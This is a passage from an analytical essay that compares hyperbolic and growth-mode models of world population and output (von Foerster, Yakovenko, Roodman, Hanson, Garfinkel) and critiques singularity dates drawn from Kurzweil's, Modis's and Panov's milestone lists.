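Yakovenko reanalysed world population from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that no single hyperbolic curve fits the whole record. Until about 3000 BC, growth was roughly exponential and so slow that population took over 1,900 years to double. Growth then gradually became faster than exponential. Had this slower pattern continued, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people, and population would reach infinity in 3130.

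Around 1700 the yearly increase in population roughly quadrupled, and a much steeper hyperbolic pattern began. Yakovenko attributes the change to the industrial revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels. He plotted one divided by the population, and from about 1800 to 2000 the points lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030, a few years from the 2026 date predicted in 1960. After 2000 the points bend away from the line. The bend comes later than the 1966 break because a lower growth rate takes decades to show up clearly in the total.

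To describe what comes next, Yakovenko replaced the time left in the equation with a quantity that never reaches zero:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Here C is 263 billion. The 32 hardly matters far from 2030, where the curve is hyperbolic, but near 2030 it keeps the population finite, with a peak of 8.23 billion. The curve then falls as steeply as it rose, so it gives the same population for 2062 as for 1998, 5.82 billion.

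The peak in 2030 follows from the choice of formula and isn't required by the data. Any curve of this form must turn down on the date when the old trend would have reached infinity. That date is also uncertain. Yakovenko cites an earlier study in which Johansen and Sornette assumed singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050. Each date gave an acceptable fit to the data up to 2000, with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. Yakovenko rejects 2040 and 2050 because the square-root formula can't match the years after 2000 with those dates, but a formula with a different kind of slowdown might.

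Recent growth already casts doubt on the forecast. Population rose by about 75 million a year between 2020 and 2023, reaching 8.06 billion in mid-2023. At that pace, it would have passed the predicted maximum by the end of 2025. A delay of ten or twenty years would be tiny on the scale of human history, as Yakovenko notes, but it would matter a great deal to anyone planning schools or pensions.

The United Nations (2024) expects growth to last much longer. It projects that the population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then slip to 10.2 billion by 2100. This projection was still current in July 2026, when the Austrian newspaper Kurier reported it in *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). Fernández-Villaverde and his co-author place the peak at about 9 billion in 2056. Even their forecast, which assumes that fertility may already be below replacement, includes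 another thirty years of growth, because the large generations already born have yet to have their children. A curve fitted only to total population misses this effect because it leaves out people's ages.

Official forecasts have nevertheless moved closer to Yakovenko's. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations put the chance that population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. A peak well before the 2080s is plausible, but one in 2030 looks very unlikely.

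### Whether the infinity is real even in the mathematics

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, object that the infinity comes from treating growth as continuous. The doomsday equation updates the growth rate at every instant. If population instead grows in yearly steps, with next year's total equal to this year's total plus a constant times the square of that total, each step adds a finite number to a finite number, so the population stays finite at every date.

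They fitted a hyperbolic curve to data from 1000 to 2020, made it match the 2020 population of 7.79 billion and obtained a singularity in 2084. With yearly steps and the same constant, the population would be about 175 billion in 2084 and about 50 trillion six years later. The stepwise model stays finite past the singularity date, but its forecasts are no more believable than an infinite population.

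The length of the step is also arbitrary. Births happen every day, and daily steps would follow the continuous curve much more closely than yearly ones. The physically important limit is the time people need to grow up and have children. Yakovenko makes the related argument that hyperbolic growth must fail once its time scale approaches a human lifespan.

Bellina and colleagues are more persuasive about the date. The predicted date moved from 2026, with data up to the 1950s, to 2084, with data up to 2020, because growth had slowed in between. Their models contain no limits on resources and no changes in family size, so the date is not an estimate of when such limits will take effect. The fit is also poor for recent years. It predicts an increase of about 120 million people a year, 60% more than the 75 million observed, although Bellina and colleagues describe these figures as being in agreement.

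### What Charlemagne could have predicted

To support their date, von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years if he had had their equation and the population evidence of his day. Elizabeth I could have predicted it to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. The 300 years are the size of Charlemagne's error, but Bellina and colleagues misreport the remark as saying that he expected a singularity 300 years after his own time.

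The claim is roughly right if Charlemagne had the complete equation, including the values of K and k. He would then need only the current population to work out the time left. Kremer's figure of 220 million for the year 800 gives a doomsday in 1671, about 350 years too early. But Charlemagne could not have known K and k, because they come from data that run up to the 1950s.

A fairer test assumes Charlemagne knew only the general form of the equation. Taking k as 1, he could have fitted a straight line to one divided by the population, using Kremer's figures for the years 1 to 800, and worked out when the line would reach zero. The last column of the table shows the result for all three rulers, to the nearest ten years.

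| Ruler and year | Error claimed in 1960 | Doomsday using the 1960 constants | Doomsday using only earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne, 800 | 300 years | 1671 | 3930 |
| Elizabeth I, 1600 | 110 years | 1948 | 2440 |
| Napoleon, 1800 | 30 years | 2010 | 2340 |

On this test, Charlemagne's forecast in 800 would have missed by about 1,900 years and Napoleon's in 1800 by about 300. Giving more weight to recent figures would have improved Napoleon's forecast, since a line through the reciprocals of the 1700 and 1800 populations alone reaches zero in 2010. But in 1800 he would have had little reason to trust one century over the seventeen before it. These errors are consistent with Yakovenko's finding that the steep trend began only around 1700, too late for anyone in 800 to extrapolate it.

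### What the good fit justified

The subtitle of the 1960 article makes the prediction conditional on the past pattern of growth continuing. "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", a 1962 reply to the article's critics, returned to this condition. A projection shows what would follow if a pattern continued, while a forecast also needs a reason to think that it will.

The equation justified two correct conclusions. The first was that growth had sped up over the long run as population rose, so neither a constant growth rate nor a logistic curve could describe the past two thousand years. The second was that this acceleration had to stop before about 2026, which was useful to know in 1960, when growth was still speeding up.

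The acceleration ended some sixty years before that date. Nothing in the fit implied that it would last until shortly before then, or showed whether it would end because of hunger, crowding, government control or parents wanting fewer children. The margin of 5.5 years measured how precisely the data fixed the date if the equation was right, and did not include the chance that the equation would stop applying.

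"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" acknowledges this problem when it applies the formula to the past. The formula gives a world population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper explains that an assumption about people who communicate loses its meaning so far back. Its assumption about how growth depends on population also stopped holding in the other direction, within ten years of publication.

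## World output: steady acceleration or a series of growth modes

Population growth began to slow in the 1960s, but the world economy kept expanding. Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019, while population rose by a quarter. Researchers still looking for a long-run acceleration therefore study output. They agree that output grows far faster now than it did in the Middle Ages, but disagree about how its growth sped up.

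One reading is that growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets larger. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted such a model to 12,000 years of output for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He re-released the paper in May 2026, with data that still end in 2019. The other reading is that history consists of a few growth modes, long periods of roughly constant growth that each give way to a much faster one. The economist Robin Hanson made the main attempt to model history this way in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats the much faster growth of the last 200 years as undisputed, and says that either pattern could have produced it.

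The growth rates and doubling times below come from the output series in Roodman's paper, which removes the effect of inflation.

| Period | Average growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BCE | 0.01% | 7,100 |
| 4000 BCE–1 CE | 0.08% | 840 |
| 1–1500 | 0.08% | 830 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.2% | 370 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 130 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 82 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 |
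| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 21 |

Growth accelerated enormously over the whole period, but it hardly accelerated between 4000 BCE and 1500 CE, and it has not accelerated since 1973.

### A growth rate that depends on size

Roodman starts from a simple rule:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of output. Sandberg's φ equals 1 + B, so growth is exponential when B is zero and hyperbolic when B is positive. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time output grows about 3.5-fold. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses an older data series, describes the growth rate as rising roughly in proportion to the size of the economy. That would put B near 1 and make the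 acceleration stronger.

The time left until infinity follows from the rule. Call the growth rate g. When output rises by 1%, g rises by B times 1%, so g itself grows at the rate B × g. This means that 1/g falls by exactly B every year. It reaches zero, where growth becomes infinite, after

years to infinity = 1 / (B × g)

At 3% growth, 1/g is 33.3, and dividing by 0.55 gives about 61 years. With B equal to 1 it would take 33 years.

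The economic argument for the rule extends Kremer's idea that more people produce more inventions, adding that a richer world can also invest more in machines, education and research. Roodman's plain-language account of the work, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), describes an imaginary economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Output quadruples, because twice the labour, capital and skills now work with technology that is twice as good. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input gains four units instead of one and rises from two to six. Output then grows ninefold, to 36.

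Robert Solow's standard growth model from the 1950s avoids this acceleration by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Roodman objects that the model produces steady growth only because Solow assumed it.

*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) derives a similar curve in a different way. It found that both world population and the surplus produced per person grew hyperbolically until 1973. Output therefore rose with the square of population, which corresponds to a B of 0.5. On an ordinary graph, such a curve looks like long stagnation followed by a sudden takeoff, but the paper treats this impression as an illusion.

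### Adding chance to the curve

An accident in one century affects all the centuries after it. If an epidemic delays an invention, output stays lower, and under Roodman's rule lower output also means slower growth. Ordinary curve fitting misses this because it treats the error in each observation as separate from what happens next. Roodman instead adds a random shock at every instant, using mathematics that financial economists developed for share prices and interest rates:

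dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first bracket contains the original rule plus δ, a constant rate of gain or loss from other causes. In the last term, dW is a small random step up or down, and σ sets the typical size of these steps. Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable, but he warns that it may misrepresent how random economic history has been. The method also works with unevenly spaced data, which matters here because the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine.

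Roodman then simulated 10,000 histories, starting from the output of 10,000 BCE. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. The date when output exploded, or became infinite, varied widely. In a smaller set of twenty simulations, one economy exploded before 3000 BCE and others had not done so by 5000 CE. Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but when the fitted model starts from 2019, it gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes. The median explosion date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

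The model's close match with the past is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model was fitted to that same past. Roodman also ran a harder test, forecasting each observation from earlier data only. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. All four observations since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. The model thus underpredicts growth during industrialisation and overpredicts it afterwards.

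The median date is 2047, rather than 61 years from 2019 (2080), because the model calculates growth from the size of the economy and ignores how fast the economy has recently grown. For 2019 output of $73.6 trillion, the fitted rule gives growth of about 7% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson examined the consequences in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. In the original model, the median date for explosive growth (above 30% a year) is 2043. When Davidson made the model start from 3.5% growth, the date moved to about 2075. When he made it start from 2%, which is closer to recent growth in the richest countries, the date moved to 2110 or later.

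Davidson attributes the slowdown to falling birth rates. The model implicitly assumes that more output leads to more people, which has not been true since about 1880. Other growth models can explain both the early acceleration and the later steady growth. In these models, each further improvement in technology takes more research than the last, so a steadily growing number of researchers produces only steady growth. Davidson would trust such models for forecasts unless something, such as advanced AI, made the number of minds at work rise with output again.

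Roodman's median date for infinite output has moved later almost as fast as time has passed. With data ending in 2000, the median was 2031, 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, 28 years away. Using every yearly figure since 1950, instead of one per decade, moves the median from 2047 to 2073. The same method gives 2175 for population and 2028 for income per person, even though output is the product of the two. Roodman considers the method best suited to output, but the range of 16 years either side of the median clearly leaves out much of the uncertainty.

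### Hanson's three modes

Hanson first described world output since two million BCE as the sum of four exponential curves, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The first two fit foraging and farming, and the last fits modern industry. The 58-year curve had no obvious historical meaning and seemed only to smooth the start of industrial growth.

Hanson therefore preferred a version with three curves and an adjustable transition between them. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, the total is

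(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the formula adds the two. A higher value makes the switch more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best fit for the change from foraging to farming was 2.4, a sharp switch, which makes sense because foraging and farming competed for the same land and labour. The best fit for the change to industry was 0.094, a very gradual switch. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better tools, so the old and new economies grew together for a long time.

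| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150-fold, compared with animal brain size |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145-fold |

If the next mode speeds growth up by as much as one of these three did, the world economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". In the abstract of the later revision, he puts the doubling time in days instead of weeks and writes that the record only "weakly suggests" such a change within a century.

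The precision comes from three speed-ups, and the first compares the growth of human output with that of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Only the other two compare one economy with another. Hanson's earlier version, with four curves, fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it gives a next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The timing of the next transition is equally uncertain. If the industrial mode multiplies output by as much as an earlier mode did, Hanson's preferred model puts the transition in 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which earlier mode is used. Another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

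Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-curve version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the following century, close to the actual 37-fold growth. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it placed the transition to industry about forty years too late.

Since then, the preferred version of Hanson's model has instead overpredicted growth, though by less than Roodman's. When two modes contribute equally, the formula puts growth halfway between their rates, which comes to about 5.5% a year in 2020. Actual growth averaged 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

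Fit to past data is only weak evidence for choosing between a hyperbola and a series of growth modes. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But it has three parameters and his own models have eight, with only 54 observations to fit. Extra parameters normally give a closer fit even if the model is wrong.

### How reliable the ancient figures are

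Nobody measured world output before modern times, so researchers estimate it by multiplying population by average income. Both figures are very uncertain for early dates. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies four million people by $400 a year, a standard estimate of bare subsistence at 1990 prices, and gets $1.6 billion. Most of the growth in the early part of the series is therefore estimated population growth.

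The population figures come largely from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Ancient censuses and estimates of how many people the land could feed provide some evidence. Totals from different authors rarely differ by more than 30%, partly because they copied and adjusted one another's figures. One database that Roodman consulted puts the uncertainty at 100% either way for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1, and 25% for 1700.

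Incomes are even harder to estimate. Roodman takes estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, average income in his series drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer. Hanson uses a series by the economist Brad De Long, who estimated early incomes from population growth. In De Long's figures income rose substantially between the years 1 and 1000, while in Maddison's it fell.

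The evidence is weakest for the foraging era. Hanson had two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE, one of them half a million people in about 750,000 BCE. Roodman noticed that the inhabited area and population density in the original source imply a population of 9.65 million. When he asked Kenneth Weiss, who wrote the source paper, Weiss readily assumed that it contained an error. The larger figure is more than twice the estimate for 10,000 BCE, so using it would make the data show a long decline during the foraging era, where Hanson's model has steady growth.

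Roodman tested how much such errors matter by lowering all the ancient figures together, by up to almost two-thirds for the earliest dates, and then raising them in the same way. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. The forecast therefore changes little if the ancient figures are all too high or all too low, but the test didn't cover cases where the figure for one century is too high and the next too low. Errors of that kind affect whether growth between the two dates appears steady or rising.

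The output estimate for a single year can determine whether the farming era looks like a constant growth mode or a gradual acceleration. In the first table, growth looks the same before and after the year 1. But if output in that year was half the estimate, which is well within the stated uncertainty, the growth rate doubled, from about 0.065% a year before it to 0.13% after.

### One break or many small ones

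In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel examined what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel doubted that the early data were good enough to show this. He also fitted a version of the growth rule to population figures up to 1700, leaving out the industrial period. The 95% range for the exponent was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth, so the data were compatible with exponential growth.

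They were also compatible with substantial acceleration, since the top of the range is close to Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel put little weight on the result because the data were poor.

Garfinkel's other objection concerns the industrial revolution. Suppose that growth had been exactly 0.08% a year until 1800 and exactly 3% ever since. The economy was always larger in the second period, so a statistical fit would show larger economies growing faster, even though size had no effect on growth in either period. In Garfinkel's view, regressions like Kremer's mostly confirm the well-known fact that growth has increased.

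Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel's hypothesis requires B to equal 1, as Kremer found for population, but growth reaches infinity at a finite date for any B above zero. Rejecting B = 1 therefore does not rule out a singularity. Roodman is right mathematically, but a forecaster also needs to know how far away the date is. With B at 0.05 and growth at 3%, it is 667 years away, and a trend that slow would be of little use for forecasting this century. Garfinkel's range for B before 1700 also includes zero.

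Roodman also defended Kremer's regressions because Kremer had checked whether his curve missed several observations in a row on the same side, as a wrong curve usually does. Roodman's own model does badly by that standard. He reports that its errors are correlated from one observation to the next, and that a correlation this strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the model were correct. The errors are high throughout the nineteenth century and fall steadily after 1960. Roodman accepted in the exchange that growth may be best seen as speeding up in episodes.

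*Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) takes the opposite position, that the industrial revolution did not change the path of growth. It claims that world output followed a single hyperbola until about 1950 and then moved to a slower path. Yet its published constants give a 1913 output of about $1.7 trillion, against $2.8 trillion in Roodman's series, and the curve they define reaches infinity in 1979. A single hyperbola that fits the earlier centuries misses much of the growth that industrialisation brought.

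After this exchange, a large break in the nineteenth century remains well supported, whether or not growth had been speeding up gradually before it. Garfinkel favoured a messier account than Hanson's. He suspected that growth in each era followed no neat formula but stayed below a rough ceiling, which rose when people began to farm and again when they industrialised. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* describes a more agnostic position, that growth has sped up before for reasons nobody fully understands and so has some chance of speeding up again.

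Roodman also pointed out that Hanson's reading may lead to a singularity too. If each mode is about 150 times faster than the last and lasts for a similar number of doublings, a mode that doubles output every two weeks gives way within months to one that doubles it every two hours or so. All later modes together last less than a day or two. Hanson thought it quite unreasonable to expect an endless series of such modes. He thought growth would meet physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

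### Evidence that could separate them

The best historical test of the two readings would be growth within the farming era, where their predictions differ. Under Hanson's constant growth mode, output should have doubled about every 900 years throughout the era. Under Roodman's fitted rule, output should have grown about three times as fast between the years 1 and 1500 as in the previous 4,000 years. In Roodman's own data, output doubled about every 830 years in both periods, which is close to Hanson's figure. This favours growth modes, though a better estimate for the year 1 could overturn this result.

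The centuries from 1500 to 1900 are less useful for deciding between steady acceleration and a series of growth modes. Growth rose in several steps, as a smooth acceleration requires, but Hanson's formula allows for a slow transition between modes and can produce much the same pattern.

Regions that had little contact with one another could provide separate tests. If growth jumped in each region soon after people there took up intensive farming, whatever the size of the local economy, that would support growth modes. Garfinkel collected studies that estimate population roughly from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, and they suggest distinct accelerations at different times in different places. But researchers may have dated the start of "intensive" farming by when population took off, and Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that these data were almost useless for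 the question. Roodman found the output figures for the Americas and Africa too sparse to model.

Future growth will provide clearer evidence. Starting from 3% a year, Roodman's rule predicts growth of 3.6% after ten years and 4.5% after twenty. The last half-century already counts against the rule. Growth averaged 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973, and from that rate the rule would have predicted infinite output around 2000. Defenders of smooth acceleration have to treat the period since 1973 as a pause or accept that the pattern has ended. On Hanson's reading, decades of steady growth are normal and are little help in predicting when the next change will come.

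Both readings could be partly right. Hanson suggests that a larger economy may have more chances to discover a faster way of growing. New modes would then arrive sooner as output rose, and over the very long run a series of abrupt changes would look like smooth acceleration.

### How much warning to expect

If growth accelerates smoothly, the rising growth rate gives decades of warning. The table shows how long growth takes to reach various rates under Roodman's rule, starting from 3% and ignoring random shocks.

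| Growth rate | Years from the start |
|---|---|
| 6% | 30 |
| 12% | 45 |
| 24% | 53 |
| Infinite | 61 |

Half the available time has passed when growth reaches 6%, a rate many countries have sustained while catching up with richer ones. Anyone following world output would still have about thirty years to notice and respond, but they would not know whether the outcome would be good. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed to almost nothing.

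On Hanson's reading, there would be far less warning. In his example, a new growth mode first noticeably affects the economy in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6%, which would turn growth of 4% into 4.24%. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had from two million BCE to 2040. Few people would recognise the first sign, because ordinary swings are much bigger. World output fell by 0.7% in 2009 and rose by 5.8% in 2010.

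The growth of small parts of the economy could give earlier notice of a new growth mode. Hanson points out that the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years in about 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Two centuries later, world output was doubling at the rate the journals had. Many things grow fast while they are small and then level off, so this approach can mislead. It is still worth trying, because a small industry that keeps growing fast can change world growth within a few years. An industry that doubles every year and makes up 0.1% of the world economy adds only a tenth of a percentage point to growth. If it keeps doubling, five years later it adds about three points, enough to double the world growth rate.

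## Lists of milestones and the claim of accelerating change

Estimates of population and output cover only the human past, so some writers look for acceleration over billions of years by listing turning points in cosmic, biological and human history. They measure the gap between each turning point and the next, and extend the pattern of shrinking gaps into the future. On one well-known list, two billion years separate the origin of life from the first cells with nuclei, but only 45 years separate the discovery of DNA's structure from the sequencing of the human genome.

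The physicist Theodore Modis compiled that list around the year 2000 and later described its weaknesses in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012). He collected 302 events from fifteen timelines, sorted them into clusters, and gave each cluster an average date. This produced 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to the Internet.

### Kurzweil's law and the date 2045

Ray Kurzweil used Modis's list as evidence for his law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that evolution uses the methods developed at one stage to create the next, so each stage arrives sooner. He says the same of technology, where success also attracts more money, which speeds progress further. In his account, each method eventually reaches its limits and another replaces it. He counts integrated circuits as the fifth technology to sustain progress in computing,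 after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors.

Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) therefore expects the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, a thousand times as much as the twentieth century. That total is correct only if progress runs through each whole decade at the rate reached at its end. Continuous doubling gives about 15,000 years. Neither figure can be checked, because nobody has defined a year of progress. If the doubling time had always been ten years, all progress before 1900 would amount to about five days at the rate of 2000. Kurzweil avoids this result by adding that the doubling time has itself shortened.

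Kurzweil's singularity is a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, although growth rates stay finite. He dates it to 2045 based on computing power, not the milestones. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he puts the combined capacity of all human brains at 10^26 calculations per second. He expects industry to add about that much computing capacity every year by the early 2030s, and a billion times as much by the mid-2040s.

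Kurzweil chose the later threshold because he thought the earlier one would not expand intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why machines that match all of humanity would not already be disruptive enough. Using the earlier threshold would move his predicted singularity forward by more than a decade. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps the 2045 date and expects people to connect their brains directly to AI by then.

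### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

The milestones give a date of their own, which Kurzweil never calculated. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, divided one by each gap to get a rate, so that a gap of 100 years becomes 0.01 milestones a year. The best fit to the list that Kurzweil had used was

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. This gives roughly one milestone per century 200 years before 2029, one per thousand years 2,000 years before, and one per billion years two billion years before.

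Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling this pattern exponential when it is hyperbolic, but both descriptions can apply to the same list. If each gap between milestones is half as long as the last, the rate of milestones grows exponentially with the number of milestones but hyperbolically with time, as with Chalmers's ever shorter design cycles.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had separately compiled a list of 20 transitions, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. The best fit for this list was 1.886 / (2027 − t). Panov and Modis had no sources in common, and most of Panov's were Russian. Only the origin of life has nearly the same name and date on both lists. Korotayev had many complaints about how both men chose and dated their events, and took the lists seriously only when he saw how closely the two formulas matched.

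Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, cites the economist Graeme Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil as three independent researchers whose calculations point to a crucial turning point around the middle of this century. Korotayev replies that Snooks did not calculate a singularity, that Kurzweil did not extrapolate the curve, and that Panov's calculation gave 2004. Korotayev also doesn't expect an explosion in 2029. World population had followed a hyperbola that pointed to 2026 but departed from it decades before then, and he thinks the pace of change in general also began to slow in about the 1970s.

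### Why the two lists agree

Each formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation in its list, so it can look like a physical law. The table compares the first formula with some of the gaps it was fitted to.

| Milestone on Modis's list | Years before 2000 | Actual gap to the next milestone (years) | Gap given by the formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 1.9 billion |
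| First mammals | 210 million | 71 million | 102 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 | 5,400 |
| Printing press | 539 | 314 | 277 |
| Structure of DNA | 50 | 45 | 38 |

The formula is off by more than a third for two of these gaps. These errors hardly affect the fit, because it uses a logarithmic scale and the gaps range from 45 years to six billion years.

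The fit mainly reflects how the events are spaced. On average, each milestone on Modis's list is slightly less than half as old as the one before. If each event were exactly half as old as the one before, the gap after each event would equal half that event's age, and the rate of events would be 2 divided by the age. This rate follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity on the date from which the ages are counted. Someone who spaced events this way in 1500 would have found a singularity in about 1500. In 1909, Henry Adams drew up a series of shrinking phases that ended in 1921 on his first set of assumptions.

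Lists of milestones might show this spacing even if history had not accelerated. Suppose important events happen at a steady rate, but an event's chance of being remembered halves whenever its age doubles. A list will then contain about as many events from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago as from 100 to 200 years ago, and it will fit a hyperbola. Modis concedes that fading memory alone could explain the pattern. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years.

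Modis's procedure may have strengthened the pattern. He grouped events using time intervals that get longer further back, which favours milestones that get closer together toward the present. A single entry, dated 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion of animal life, the spread of plants onto land and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, while the last hundred years have three entries. Modis also assumes that all milestones are equally important and defines the change each one brings as its importance divided by the gap that follows, so shorter gaps mean faster change by definition.

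By Modis's own account, only twelve of the fifteen timelines were independent. One was his own guesswork, and he supplied the dates for another, in both cases under the influence of those twelve. Kurzweil's use of the same list adds no further evidence.

Panov's list is better evidence, since he worked separately. But he too was looking back from around 2000, so he could easily have shared the same bias towards recent events. The differences between the lists also count against a law of history. If such a law governed the great transitions, two careful researchers should largely agree on them. Modis lists ten transitions between 400 million and 150,000 years ago and Panov lists seven, and few of them match well.

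Some of the acceleration is certainly real. By Panov's dates, toolmakers took more than a million years to get from the first stone tools to standardised, symmetrical ones. No industrial revolution could have happened in that period and been forgotten. But the lists can't establish the exact shape of the acceleration or when it ends.

The singularity date depends almost entirely on the last few events. Moving it from 2029 to 2129 would change the formula's gap after the first stone tools by only 49 years in a million. Both lists have an entry for about 1950 and another for the 1990s. Multiplying the gap between them by the constant in each formula and adding the result to 1950 gives 2027 for Panov (1950 + 41 × 1.886) and 2042 for Modis (1950 + 45 × 2.054).

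Other ways of fitting the same lists give other dates. Bellina and colleagues obtained 2016 for Panov's list, with a margin of 3 years, and 2058 for Modis's, with a margin of 18 years. They counted Modis's ages back from 2020, although he had counted from 2000, and correcting this changes 2058 to 2038. Fits to Panov's list alone have dated the singularity to 2004, 2016 and 2027.

### Modis's S-curve

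Modis himself thinks the singularity can't happen. He argues that natural growth follows an S-curve because it depends on how much has already been achieved and how much remains possible. Kurzweil accepts that single technologies follow S-curves but expects new ones to keep replacing them. Modis answers that a series of small S-curves forms a larger one, which also levels off.

Modis plotted the change brought by each milestone and fitted two curves, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the gains along an S-curve. The bell curve fitted slightly better, though he calls this a weak argument. The bell curve peaks in the mid-1990s, and because it is symmetrical, it implies that the universe will last roughly another 15 billion years.

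The exponential curve put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with a new one every six days by 2022, while the bell curve put them in 2033, 2078 and 2146. The exponential forecast failed, as milestones came nowhere near that often. The bell curve did better, but Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, now counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet, at least about eight years before the one forecast for 2033. His revised curve, based on 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, puts the next one in 2050–2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, again suggests that the flow of novelty may soon begin to slow.

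Continuing Korotayev's formula from 1995 would have given milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and late 2026. An enthusiast could find a candidate for each date, such as gene editing for 2012, because nobody decided beforehand how important an event must be to count as a milestone.

Modis's 2012 chapter also applies S-curves to ordinary statistics, which are easier to check.

| Forecast | Outcome |
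|---|---|
| AIDS reaches a ceiling of 2.3% of US deaths in the late 1990s (from data up to 1988) | The share levelled off near there by 1995, then fell |
| Internet use outside the US and EU rises to 33% in ten years, then pauses | About two-thirds of the whole world was online by 2024 |
| US economic growth slows progressively from 2013 | The economy grew faster in the ten years after 2013 than in the ten before |
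| Transistors per processor increase less than eightfold from the level of about 2012 | The number rose from about 3 billion in Intel's Poulson (2012) to 114 billion in Apple's M1 Ultra (2022), which joins two chips |

Three of the four forecasts placed the slowdown in growth too early. Modis is probably right that every such trend has a ceiling, but the early part of a curve is a poor guide to how high that ceiling is. When he fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1,750 billion people. Using only data from 1900 onwards gave a ceiling of fewer than ten billion.

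In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) also offers a physical argument for a coming decline. He notes that disorder in a closed system always increases, while complexity first rises and then falls. Milk poured into coffee, for example, forms intricate swirls before it mixes evenly. But the Earth receives energy from the sun, so it isn't a closed system, and this argument can't be used to date a decline in human complexity.

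### Energy flow instead of milestones

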